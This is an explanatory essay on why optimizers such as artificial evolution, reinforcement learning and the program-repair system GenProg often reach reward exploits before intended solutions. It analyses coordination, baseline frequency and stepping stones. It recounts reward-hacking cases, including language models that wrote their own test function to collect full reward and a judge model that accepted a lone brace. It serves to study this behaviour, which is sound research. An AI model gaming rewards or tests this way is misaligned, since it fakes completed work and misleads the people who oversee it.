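# Why exploits are often easier for optimizers to reach than intended solutions

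## The claim and the background it needs

An optimizer, such as artificial evolution or reinforcement learning, is a procedure that changes a system step by step to raise a score. The score stands in for something a designer wants, such as a robot that walks or a program that works, but sometimes it rises without the designer getting that result. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and recorded cases go back to at least 1994. A common explanation is that exploiting a loophole in the score takes less work than learning the intended skill, so the optimizer finds the loophole first and then stays with it.

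GenProg, which Westley Weimer and three colleagues published in 2009, repairs software automatically. A user gives it a broken program and a set of tests, and it edits the program until all the tests pass. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort its input, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. According to Weimer's keynote slides, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013), GenProg's repair was to "always output the empty set". An empty list has nothing out of order, so it passed the tests.

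This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. GenProg is the optimizer. The *reward* is the number the optimizer is built to increase, here the number of tests passed. Researchers in artificial evolution call it *fitness*. The *intended solution* is the behaviour the designer hoped the reward would produce, here a program that sorts. An *exploit* is a behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designer wanted, here a program that returns an empty list.

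An exploit existed because tests cover only part of what people want from a program. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* that it is always possible to construct a program that satisfies such a partial specification and fails the full one. It is harder to explain why the search ended at the exploit. A program that really sorted would have passed the same tests and earned the same reward, so the reward gave no reason to prefer the empty list. The natural suspicion is that the empty list was easier to reach.

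Weimer's slides offer some support for this. With more tests, GenProg produced a better repair of the sorting program. Something similar happened with nullhttpd, a small web server that attackers could break into through one type of request (POST). With five tests, GenProg removed the POST function altogether, but adding a sixth was enough to get a high-quality repair. So GenProg could presumably have reached a good repair with five tests too, but found the one that removed the function first.

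Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) got a different result in a larger check, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They took the GenProg runs that had produced incorrect patches on a standard set of defects, strengthened the tests and ran GenProg again, but it produced no patches. Perhaps GenProg's edits could not express the correct repairs, or its search could not find them. For most of these defects, the broken program fails only one test, so an edit improves the score only if the program then passes every test.

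### How the two kinds of search work

Artificial evolution broadly resembles biological evolution. The experimenter starts with a population of candidates, copies them with small random changes, scores every copy, and uses the high scorers to produce the next generation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. The next generation descends from the controllers that made the robot walk farthest.

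GenProg does this with source code. A mutation deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the same program, or swaps two statements. GenProg compiles each altered program, runs the tests, discards the lower-scoring half of the population and repeats. It stops when a program passes every test.

Reinforcement learning usually improves a single system by trial and error. The system follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing its next action from what it currently observes. The policy is usually a neural network. It gives each available action a probability, so two tries at the same task can go differently. One complete try is an *attempt* (also called an "episode" or "rollout"). In policy-gradient methods, a widely used family, the training program runs a batch of attempts, adds up the reward each earned, and adjusts the network so that actions from better-than-average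 attempts become more probable and actions from worse-than-average attempts become less probable. Then it runs another batch with the changed policy.

Training crudely credits or blames each action for the reward that comes after it, whether or not the action caused that reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the Lehman collection, describes a simulated robot that walks perfectly for ten seconds, falls, and thrashes on the ground for the rest of the attempt. The penalties for the energy it wastes thrashing also count against the good steps it took before the fall. Designers therefore often end the attempt when the robot falls, so that training can reinforce the walking.

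Both procedures use only the score, and neither can strengthen a behaviour that never occurs, because evolution needs a candidate that shows the behaviour and a policy gradient needs an attempt that contains it. A lot therefore depends on the *baseline frequency* of a behaviour, which is how often it occurs before any reward has reinforced it. For a robot controller with random initial settings, the baseline frequency of competent walking is practically zero. A large language model, however, has already learned from a vast body of human text and code when reinforcement learning begins, and it may solve a given task, or cheat at it, some of the time from the first batch.

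### What the proponents say

Lehman and colleagues write that it is "often functionally simpler for evolution to exploit loopholes in the quantitative measure" than to achieve the outcome the experimenter wanted. In their account, this worsens an existing problem, which is that experimenters overestimate how well a simple number captures their goal.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, consider the problem from the designer's side. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over instead. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the blue block. Omitting one of these conditions makes the specification too broad and "potentially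 easier to satisfy with a degenerate solution". This claim is more cautious than the statement about evolution, and it comes with a reason, which is that a solution has fewer conditions to meet.

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, pictures reinforcement learning as a demon that hunts for "the laziest possible local optima". A local optimum is a behaviour that no small change improves, though a very different one might score far better. Irpan admits that the picture is a bit ridiculous but says he finds it productive.

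Irpan's essay also gives a reason to doubt the claim. He says reward hacking implies a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer intended, and he calls it the exception. In his experience, a policy getting stuck in a poor local optimum is much more common. On this view, settling for easily reached solutions is a general problem with search that can occur even when the reward is good, and exploits are only the cases that people retell.

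The most recent form of the claim comes from Dharna and colleagues, who write that an optimization process will use whatever surrounds a task if that offers "an easier path to higher returns" than the task itself. Their example is a team of agents trained to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in computer player then took over and fought competently for them. Leaving the area was simpler than winning as intended, which would have required every agent to learn precise control of its unit and all of them to learn to fight together.

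Dharna and colleagues also observe that evolution and reinforcement learning keep producing closely related exploits, such as simulated robots that travel without using their feet. They conclude that reward hacking is not specific to any one algorithm. If they are right, an explanation should rest on something both methods share. That could be how easy exploits are to reach, although "easier" has several meanings in these passages and some famous exploits took long training or considerable skill to find.

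### Three premises

Together, these remarks suggest an argument with three premises: exploits often need less coordination than intended solutions, search finds behaviour earlier when it needs less coordination, and the behaviour found first becomes established. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true, so each needs its own evidence.

*Coordination* here means the number of choices that must all be right together before any extra reward arrives. Program repair provides some solid evidence for the premise about exploits. Qi and colleagues examined 110 GenProg patches that actually passed their tests and found that 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, made either by removing a line or block or by inserting a return or exit statement that kept later code from running. A single deletion in lightly tested code requires about as little coordination as any edit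 could. The human repairs usually changed the program's logic or added to it.

An optimizer can also reach an exploit first when the exploit is no simpler than the intended solution. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted the patches that two later repair systems, SPR and Prophet, could produce. The correct patches among them were all small but rare, typically no more than one per defect. For most of the programs, wrong patches that passed every test outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, sometimes by a thousand to one. A search through such a space will therefore tend to find a wrong patch first, whether or not the correct one needs more coordination.

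The premise about search concerns *discovery*, the first time that search produces a rewarded behaviour. Random variation seldom gets many choices right at once, so behaviour that depends on only a few should turn up sooner. This can fail when there are *stepping stones*, intermediate behaviours that earn some reward and lead towards a better behaviour. Search may discover a long skill with good stepping stones before a short trick that has none.

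It can also fail because of where training starts. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned Minecraft from videos of human play and then trained further with reinforcement learning. A player could click on a recipe and quickly close the window to make an item appear in the inventory without crafting it, and the reward counted this phantom item as real. Agents that started from the general video model learned the glitch, but those that started from a model of only the first few minutes of human play, when people reliably craft tables and simple tools, did not, even though it was available to them too. The researchers hypothesize that the second group began with a stronger habit of crafting properly.

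Once discovered, an exploit becomes common in a training run only through *amplification*, the growth of a behaviour's frequency as reward reinforces it. Irpan describes a run of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for forward speed, in which the robot ended up scooting along on its back. His best guess is that random movement led the policy to fall forward, which earned more reward than standing still, and that the policy did this often enough to "burn in" the habit. Adding a burst of force then turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more reward and became a habit too. By then, learning to move while upside down was probably easier than learning to get up and run. At each step, the policy's current behaviour generated the training data, so the data included little running. The early behaviour took hold even though the reward was a fair measure of what the designer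 wanted.

GenProg keeps the first success it finds because its search stops there. Reinforcement learning continues, so an agent can drop an early exploit if it finds something with a higher reward. In Minecraft, the phantom items can't be used to make anything else. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that already knows how to craft and mine would abandon the glitch, because it would bring a small immediate gain but a much larger loss over the whole attempt.

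The word "often" makes this a claim about frequency, for which anecdotes are poor evidence. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. The sequel presents 26, and Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020. None of these collections counts the runs in which the optimizer learned the intended skill even though a loophole was available, and few people would think to record such a run. Lehman and colleagues say that a gap between the measure and the goal is likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners. They are estimating its share of the surprises, so its share of all runs could still be large or small.

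In program repair, researchers can calculate how often a system finds a correct patch, because they can check the patches it produces. Qi and colleagues found that GenProg had produced a correct patch for 2 of 105 reported defects, though 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes to the software with no bug to fix. The figures depend on the tests. The exception in Long and Rinard's data was the programming language PHP, whose test suite had about ten times as many tests as any other program's. Wrong patches for PHP outnumbered correct ones by only tens to one, and for three defects every patch that passed was correct. The figures also depend on the range of the search. When Long and Rinard let the two systems consider more kinds of edit in more places, the search included correct patches for more defects, but the systems often found fewer of them, because testing the extra candidates took time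 and more wrong patches passed first.

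## What "easier to reach" can mean

An exploit can be easier than the intended solution in at least five senses, and people who call loopholes "simpler" or "easier" seldom say which they mean. The exploit may need less coordination. It may have a shorter description, meaning that it takes fewer symbols to specify exactly what the agent does. It may have a higher baseline frequency. Stepping stones may lead to it. Or it may be easy only because the agent already has the skills it requires, which another agent would first have to learn.

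Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, defines coordination exactly for searches that learn about a candidate only from its score. Each search fills in the blanks in a short program, such as which operation to perform at each step, starting from a candidate that scores badly. A set of blanks is coupled if changing only some of them never alters the score, but some change to all of them at once improves it. The size of the largest coupled set is the *coupling width*. It depends on the starting candidate, so the same behaviour can need a lot of coordination from one starting point and very little from another.

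Silva also constructs problems in which the number of unknown choices stays fixed and only the coupling width varies. With 12 unknown yes-or-no choices, the best possible search needs an average of 7 tries if the score responds to each choice separately, 15 if it responds only to complete groups of three, and about 2,050 if it responds only when all 12 are right. Writing down the answer takes 12 bits in every version, so description length can't explain any of the difference.

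### A keypad and a corridor

In a hypothetical maze, an agent can score 100 points in two ways. One is a keypad that gives all 100 points for a single 12-digit code and nothing for any other. The builders left it in for testing, so using it is an exploit. The intended solution is a corridor with 100 junctions, at each of which the agent goes left or right. A correct turn gives one point, a wrong turn ends the attempt, and the correct turns follow no pattern. The table compares the two for an agent that has picked one and then acts at random.

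| Measure | Keypad | Corridor | Easier by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination before the first reward | 12 digits | 1 turn | Corridor |
| Shortest description | about 40 bits | about 100 bits | Keypad |
| Baseline frequency of the whole behaviour | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 10³⁰ | Keypad |
| Baseline frequency of the first reward | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 2 | Corridor |
| Stepping stones | none | 99 paid turns | Corridor |
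| Skills presupposed | pressing keys | turning | Neither |

The corridor is far easier. A learner that remembers which turns earned a reward gets through it in about 51 attempts on average. Finding the code takes about half a trillion attempts, or roughly 16 years at a thousand codes per second. Description length therefore ranks the two tasks in the wrong order. A short description is useful to someone who has it, but a search guided only by the score gets no information about what the description contains.

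Baseline frequency also gives the wrong answer if it refers to the whole behaviour. An untrained agent practically never walks the whole corridor, but it can still learn to, because reward makes the first turn reliable, then the second, and so on. In this maze, baseline frequency gives the right answer only if it refers to the first thing that earns reward.

Coordination and stepping stones both favour the corridor, but they are different properties. Suppose the corridor ended at a locked door with a 12-digit code, and the intended solution was to open that door. The first reward would still take only one correct turn, but the rewarded turns would lead only as far as the door. Coordination concerns a single gap between one reward and the next, while stepping stones concern whether a series of small gaps leads all the way to the behaviour. Counting choices is also only a rough measure, because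 a turn has two possible values and a digit has ten. Twelve turns therefore have 4,096 possible combinations, while twelve digits have a trillion.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, report a real case like the keypad. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems and used a second model to judge its answers. One of their judges accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of the problems they checked. Although that exploit is only one character long, just 5 of the 76,800 answers in a run against that judge belonged to any of 14 known types of exploit, and no exploit became common.

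*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports a controlled experiment on stepping stones. It used digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processing time. An organism could earn extra time by performing logic functions, the hardest of which, EQU, compares two strings of bits position by position. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded eight simpler functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded EQU alone, even though those populations tried more variants on average. All the populations started from the same ancestor and used the same instructions, so the length of an EQU program and its baseline frequency were the same in both groups.

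In 19 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, a single mutation completed it. By then the function typically depended on more than two dozen instructions, most of which had evolved earlier. No particular simpler function was essential. When Lenski and colleagues stopped rewarding one or two of them, about a third of the populations still evolved EQU.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) combines several of these properties in one number, the *effective horizon*. Suppose an algorithm tries every sequence of actions up to some number of steps ahead, then plays randomly from there. The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps it needs to find the best next action this way. In the paper's example with a single rewarded sequence, which works like the keypad, the effective horizon is about as long as the whole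 task. In its example with a reward for every correct action, the effective horizon hardly grows with the length of the task. The same is true if the agent receives all its points at the end of the attempt, because more correct actions still earn more points.

The effective horizon also makes good predictions outside toy examples. PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, solved 95 of the 155 game environments that Laidlaw and colleagues studied. Across those 95, estimates based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed. Estimates based only on the number of actions and the length of the task had a correlation of 0.24.

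### Exploits that presuppose a skill

Now suppose somebody has written the 12-digit code in words on the wall above the keypad. An agent that can read gets 100 points on its first visit. For an agent that can't read, the keypad is as hard as before, even though the code, the reward and the maze are the same for both agents.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models in a similar setting, using medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. The researchers told the models in the prompt that run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but didn't show them the function. A model could therefore write its own run_tests(), and the training program would run it and give full reward if it passed, which presumably took only a few lines that check nothing.

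This exploit takes much less work than solving a hard problem, but only for a model that can already program. A network that typed random lowercase letters and underscores would produce the nine characters of "run_tests" about once in 7.6 trillion tries, and it would still have to put a valid function around them. The models already had the programming skill, so the exploit was easy to reach before reinforcement learning began.

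Skill therefore also affects the other measures. A competent programmer, human or machine, treats "define a function that does nothing" as one choice, while a random typist has to make dozens. We therefore have to specify the agent when we count how many choices must be coordinated. A more capable agent can also have more easy exploits than a less capable one in the same environment.

### Payoff and number

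An optimizer can also settle on an exploit for reasons unrelated to ease, such as a higher reward. Suppose an agent has a box with two buttons. Pressing the left one is the intended behaviour and earns one point, while pressing the right one earns two because of a wiring mistake. At first the agent presses both equally often. It will end up pressing the right one, although that button is no easier to press by any of the five measures.

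The boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Dharna and colleagues include in their collection, fits this explanation. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race but rewarded it with the game's score. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, which scored more than finishing the course normally could. An optimizer that had found both behaviours would still have kept circling, so the case is weak evidence that exploits are easier to reach, even if circling was easier to learn. GenProg's empty list, which scored no higher than real sorting, is better evidence.

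The other reason is that there may be more exploits than intended solutions. Suppose a box has 100 buttons that each give one point, but only one works as the designer intended and the other 99 are faulty. A search that presses buttons at random and stops at the first success will end with an exploit 99 times in 100, even though no single faulty button is easier to find than the intended one.

Program repair resembles this second box in that wrong patches greatly outnumber correct ones, but trying candidates in a sensible order can make the correct ones easier to reach without increasing their number. SPR ranks candidate patches by hand-written rules of thumb, and Prophet ranks them by their resemblance to successful human patches. Long and Rinard report that the standard search range contained a correct patch for 19 defects. The first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 of the 19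 with SPR and for 15 with Prophet.

The number of solutions and the ease of reaching one often go together, though they are different. Krakovna and colleagues link the two in their remark about overly broad specifications, but breadth concerns only how many solutions a specification accepts. If the keypad in the maze stopped checking the last digit, ten codes would work instead of one. The agent would still have to get 11 digits right at once, so it would still learn the corridor first.

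The number of exploits affects how easy they are to reach as a group. If 99 faulty buttons each have a baseline frequency of 1%, the group has a baseline frequency of 99%. Anyone who claims that exploits are easier to reach therefore needs to specify whether they are comparing the intended solution with one exploit or with all of them together. To test ease alone, an experimenter can allow only one exploit, give it the same reward as the intended solution, and vary how hard the exploit is.

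### The circularity objection

If the only evidence that an exploit was easy is that the optimizer found it, then "optimizers find easy exploits" is true by definition and explains nothing. Accounts of famous cases come close to this. Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, rewarding them for speed over the ground, and got tall, rigid bodies that toppled over. A caption in Lehman and colleagues describes this as evolution discovering that falling is "simpler" than active locomotion. That is plausible, because a falling tower doesn't need to control its joints. But the anecdote includes no measurement of simplicity, and it is easy to think of a reason once the result is known. Lehman and colleagues warn about this hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was.

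Researchers can test the claim that an exploit is easier to reach by choosing a measure of ease and recording its value before the run. The claim can then turn out to be false, because the optimizer may not end up using the exploit that the measure rated easiest to reach.

The most practical measure is baseline frequency, which researchers find by running the starting policy many times and counting how often the exploit appears. Lyu and colleagues did this for 14 types of exploit, after planting them in the model's training data because it almost never tried them otherwise. They multiplied each exploit's frequency by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs in which an exploit took hold, the one with the highest product took hold first. Ranking by frequency alone would have identified the right exploit in only 2 of the 12, so the useful measure is how often an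 exploit both occurs and earns reward.

If a behaviour never appears in 4,000 samples, its frequency is probably below about 1 in 1,300, but the samples can't show how far below. A long training run will soon come across a behaviour with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, but not one with a frequency of 1 in a trillion. Baseline frequency also doesn't determine when an exploit becomes common during training. Deng and colleagues found that a model that cheated more often before training could take considerably longer to reach cheating in half its attempts. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all changed the timing.

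Researchers can fix coordination in advance if they know the exploit and how the scoring works, which is easiest when they built the exploit themselves. They can fix the stepping stones by deciding what to reward, as Lenski and colleagues did. That team expected EQU to evolve much less often without rewards for simpler functions, a prediction the experiment could have disproved. Researchers can test skills separately, for example by asking a model to write a small function before training starts.

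Description length is a more awkward measure. No general procedure can compute the shortest description of a behaviour, though anyone can write a description beforehand and use its length as an upper limit. That would answer the charge of circularity, but description length would still rank the keypad as easier than the corridor. It therefore needs a further argument to connect it with search, perhaps from how neural networks learn.

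The effective horizon depends only on the environment, the reward and the starting policy, so it too is independent of the outcome. But calculating it requires a complete table of the environment's states and what every action does in each. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for short stretches of video games, some with tens of millions of states. Nobody could do it for a language model writing software. A general shortcut is unlikely, because *A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization* (2007) proves that no measure can predict difficulty both quickly and for every problem, unless certain assumptions about the limits of computation are wrong. The proof does not rule out measures that work on one family of tasks.

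Researchers can't measure in advance how easy an exploit is to reach if nobody has thought of it. After training, they can still sample a saved copy of the starting policy and count how often it shows the behaviour, because that count doesn't depend on how training turned out. They would need to do the same for exploits that the optimizer didn't end up using, since an exploit that was easy to reach by this measure but never became common is evidence against the claim.

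## How long search takes to find a rewarded behaviour

The premise that search finds a behaviour sooner when the behaviour needs less coordination is easiest to check for blind search, in which an agent picks actions at random and learns nothing until it gets a reward. If the agent has A possible actions at each step and must get k choices right in a row to earn a reward, it gets each choice right with probability 1/A and all k with probability 1/Aᵏ. It therefore needs Aᵏ attempts on average.

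An agent choosing at random among four actions needs an average of 4⁵, or 1,024, attempts to find an exploit that takes five right moves, and 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, to find a skill that takes 15. At ten attempts per second, that is under two minutes for the exploit and about 3.4 years for the skill. If both are available in the same environment, the agent has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the skill first.

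These are averages. Luck and the number of routes to the exploit both change how many attempts the agent needs, but by far less than a factor of a million. The agent has a 63% chance of finding the exploit within 1,024 attempts, though about one run in 20 will take more than 3,000. If 64 different sequences of five moves triggered the exploit, the average would fall to 16 attempts.

If the agent instead earns a point for each correct step of the skill and repeats that step reliably from then on, it has to guess only the next step. Each guess takes four attempts on average, so the 15 steps take about 60. The agent then learns the skill about 17 times sooner than the exploit, even though the skill is three times as long. In 60 attempts, it would have had only a 6% chance of finding the exploit's five unrewarded moves.

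Most tasks lie between these extremes. If the reward comes after every third step, the search has to find five sequences of three moves, which takes about 320 attempts. If it comes after every fifth step, the skill takes about 3,072 attempts, and the exploit again takes fewer. If the first seven steps each earn a point but the last eight earn nothing until all are right, the skill takes about 65,564 attempts, all but 28 of them spent on the last eight steps. The longest unrewarded stretch therefore largely determines how long the search takes, while the total length of the behaviour matters little.

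Mitchell, Holland and Forrest measured a speedup of this kind in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* The goal was a string of 64 ones, divided into eight blocks of eight, and a block raised the score only when it was complete. Guessing whole strings would take about 18 billion billion tries. Their simple hill climber flipped one random bit at a time and kept the change unless the score fell. It needs about 301 tries to complete a single block, not far above the 256 needed by blind guessing. They predicted 6,549 tries for all eight blocks, which is more than eight times the figure for one because many later flips are wasted on blocks that are already complete. The average over 200 runs was 6,179.

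They also tried a genetic algorithm, a form of artificial evolution that combines parts of two parent strings. They expected it to need fewer tries, but it took 61,334 on average. Once one string had a complete block, its copies spread through the population, along with any wrong bits elsewhere in the string. The unrewarded stretches were the same for both methods, so their length gives only a rough idea of how long a particular search will take.

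### What an agent can learn without reward

Reinforcement learning theorists study unrewarded stretches using a problem called the *combination lock*. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a version in which the agent has to get through a chain of H steps. At each step, one action leads onward and the other ends the attempt. A common way to explore is to take the action that currently looks best and occasionally a random one. This is somewhat inefficient when a task involves only one decision, but in the lock the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with H, because the agent has to guess all H actions correctly in a single attempt to reach the reward.

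The monograph limits this result to agents that don't adapt how they explore. An agent that remembered which actions had ended earlier attempts would rule out one wrong action with each failure, so it would need at most H + 1 attempts. For a lock with 30 steps, that means 31 attempts instead of about a billion. The agent would still earn no reward before the end, but it could see where its actions led. A keypad that reacts only to the complete code gives no such information, so no method of exploring can guarantee a similar reduction in attempts.

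A designer can also shorten the search by changing the order of training. *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper about using reinforcement learning to find the shapes molecules take, analyses a series of locks, each one step longer than the last. Learning the longest lock directly by random exploration takes on the order of 2ᵀ samples, where T is its length. An agent that works through the series and keeps what it has learned has to discover only one more step in each new lock before it gets the reward. It needs on the order of A × T³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions. For T = 30 and two actions, the formulas give about a billion samples for learning directly and 54,000 for working through the series.

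### Waiting for mutations

The same arithmetic applies to evolution. Suppose an improvement needs m particular mutations, each occurring with probability u per offspring, and an individual with only some of them dies. An offspring gets all m at once with probability uᵐ. A population of N has N offspring per generation, so the wait is about 1/(N uᵐ) generations. The table shows this wait for N = 1,000 and u = 0.001, and the much shorter wait when having only some of the mutations is harmless.

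| Mutations needed | Wait if all must occur at once | Wait if having only some is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 generation | 1 generation |
| 2 | 1,000 generations | about 32 generations |
| 3 | 1,000,000 generations | about 180 generations |

When the mutations must occur together, each additional one multiplies the wait by 1/u, which is 1,000 here. The population would have to be 1,000 times as large to make up for one additional mutation.

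The last column comes from a formula in *The waiting time for m mutations* (Schweinsberg, 2008), which models how cells become cancerous. Most *neutral* mutations, which neither help nor harm, soon die out, but a few spread by luck, and the next mutation can then occur in any of the descendants. Out of 32 lineages that each start with a neutral mutation, the largest will have roughly 32², or about 1,000, members over its lifetime. With u = 0.001, one of them will probably acquire the second mutation. About one new lineage starts in each generation, so the wait is about 32 generations.

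The formula gives a wait of 1/(N × u^1.5) for two mutations and 1/(N × u^1.75) for three. If the mutations had to occur simultaneously, the powers of u would be 2 and 3. The formula assumes that N × u is well below 1. Here it is exactly 1, so the time a lineage takes to grow is not negligible, and the figures of 32 and 180 are somewhat too low. They are still far below the 1,000 and 1,000,000 for simultaneous mutations. A partial behaviour can therefore help search even if it adds no reward, as long as it doesn't reduce reward.

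An intermediate step shortens the search less when it is harmful. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* analyses a population that can improve through either one useful mutation or a better combination of two. In a large population, a first mutation that is harmful on its own hardly ever takes over, but the second can still occur among its few carriers before they die out. Biologists call this *stochastic tunnelling*. The more harmful the first mutation is, the sooner its carriers die out, and the closer the wait for the combination gets to the wait for two simultaneous mutations.

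In reinforcement learning, the number of attempts per training step plays a similar role to population size. Suppose an exploit has a baseline frequency of 0.1%. The chance that a batch of 16 attempts contains it is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%, and for a batch of 64 it is 6.2%. Over 100 steps, the chance of seeing it at least once is 80% with the smaller batches and 99.8% with the larger ones.

The agent needs 1,000 attempts on average to find the exploit, whatever the batch size. These take about 63 steps with batches of 16 and about 16 steps with batches of 64. The policy changes after every batch, so with smaller batches it changes more times before the exploit first occurs, and those changes can make the exploit rarer or more common.

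### Rewards that lead away from the goal

Search has no direction where nothing is rewarded. A *deceptive* reward is worse, because the score improves as the search moves away from the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, they first have to push further in, which looks like the opposite of progress.

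David Goldberg, a researcher on genetic algorithms, introduced the idea in 1987. In one of his examples, the search has to find the highest-scoring string of three bits, which is 111 with a score of 30. The string 000 scores 28, 001 scores 26, 010 scores 22 and 100 scores 14, while the other three score nothing. Strings that begin with 0 average 19 points and strings that begin with 1 average 11. Zeros also have the higher average in the second and third positions, and strings that begin with 00 do better on average than those that begin with 11. A search that judges each part by the average score of the strings containing it will therefore assemble 000. Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993), in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, note that when a problem with one best answer is deceptive in all its parts, the false answer must be the exact opposite of the right one.

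Goldberg, Korb and Deb, in *Messy Genetic Algorithms*, tested an ordinary genetic algorithm on a 30-bit problem made of ten deceptive three-bit pieces. With the bits in a random order, it got about three-quarters of them wrong. With the worst order, in which combining two parents was most likely to break up the right groups, it got every bit wrong. Goldberg, Deb and Korb (1990), in *An Investigation of Messy Genetic Algorithms*, count 1,024 local optima in this problem, only one of which is the global optimum.

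A deceptive reward can make search slower than random guessing. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020) discusses the Trap function, in which the score improves with every bit the search changes from 0 to 1, but the string of all zeros scores best. A simple evolutionary algorithm soon reaches the string of all ones, from which it can improve only by changing every bit at once. For a string of s bits, this takes on the order of sˢ tries, whereas guessing at random takes about 2ˢ. With ten bits, that is roughly ten billion tries against about a thousand. The paper proposes favouring the scores that have occurred least often, whether good or bad. An algorithm that did this took almost exactly as long on the Trap function as on the version without the trap.

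Researchers designed these functions to mislead, so they don't show how often ordinary rewards are misleading. Lehman and Stanley's experiment is closer to practice, because a sensible designer might choose its fitness measure. They evolved neural networks to steer simulated robots through a maze and scored each robot by how close it was to the goal when time ran out. Some dead ends lay close to the goal, so a robot that stopped in one scored well. To do better, its descendants had to take a route that led away from the goal at first, and robots that got only partway along it scored worse.

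For comparison, the researchers used *novelty search*, which ignores the goal. It gives a robot a high score for finishing far from where other robots have finished, including earlier robots archived for their novel behaviour. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search evolved a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs, after an average of 35,109 evaluations. Evolution towards the goal succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and a control with random fitness succeeded in 4, so distance to the goal was apparently no better a guide than chance in that maze.

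The easier maze was less deceptive. Both methods solved it in all 40 runs, but evolution towards the goal took 56,334 evaluations on average, compared with 18,274 for novelty search, and produced networks with nearly three times as many connections. Random selection solved this maze in 21 of 40 runs, so the distance measure did help guide the search here.

Novelty search can also reward behaviour that is easier than solving the task. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, a robot could keep finishing somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning to steer through the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and evolution towards the goal in 2.

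*PC-PG* (2020) tests agents on combination locks with misleading rewards. The agent's first action takes it into one of two H-step locks, and random actions have a 1 in 10ᴴ chance of getting through. Each right move loses the agent 1/H of a point, while a wrong move loses nothing but leads to a dead state. An agent that follows the immediate reward therefore learns to make a wrong move immediately. One agent, trained with PPO, received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. It reached the end of one lock but succeeded in only about half the runs, presumably because it often didn't go back to try the other lock.

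### Rewards for partial progress

Designers try to avoid long unrewarded stretches by adding *shaping rewards* for intermediate progress. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. To win, a player must retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Agents win so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for winning alone. Researchers therefore often train them on the game's score, which also increases when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper.

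Points earned during a game can help an agent learn to win, but they can also reinforce other behaviour. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. If only winning had been rewarded, this would have earned nothing, so training would not have reinforced it.

Suppose that in the 15-step skill, one of the four moves takes the agent back a step, and the agent earns a step's point again each time it repeats that step. Once it has learned the first step, it needs only two right moves to find the exploit, one back and one forward. That takes about 16 attempts, compared with about 60 for the whole skill. In an attempt that lasts 100 moves, the agent earns 15 points by completing the skill and about 50 by going back and forth. The designer could remove this exploit by deducting a point for every step back, but would first have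 to notice it.

Dharna and colleagues describe StarCraft II agents whose designers rewarded them for damaging the enemy's health or shields, because rewarding only victory would have given the agents little feedback. One type of enemy has shields that recover over time. The agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. The damage reward had taught the agents to attack, which they needed to do to win. But once they could attack, the exploit only required them to stop at the right moment and wait.

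A bonus for exploration can have the same effect. One developer wanted an agent to explore the world of the video game Pokémon Red, so he rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The bonus helped the agent leave the starting room quickly, but the agent then stayed in a part of the first town where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new images. Going on to the next town was a much harder way to earn the bonus. After the developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

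Shaping rewards can also help an agent find the intended skill. Without them, the skill may be practically impossible to discover, and in the StarCraft and Pokémon cases the agent learned something it needed from them. Whether a particular shaping reward helps depends on how far the agent must still search without reward on the paths to the intended skill and to any exploit. A designer who checks only the path to the intended skill can easily miss a shorter path to an exploit.

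### Systems that do not start from random actions

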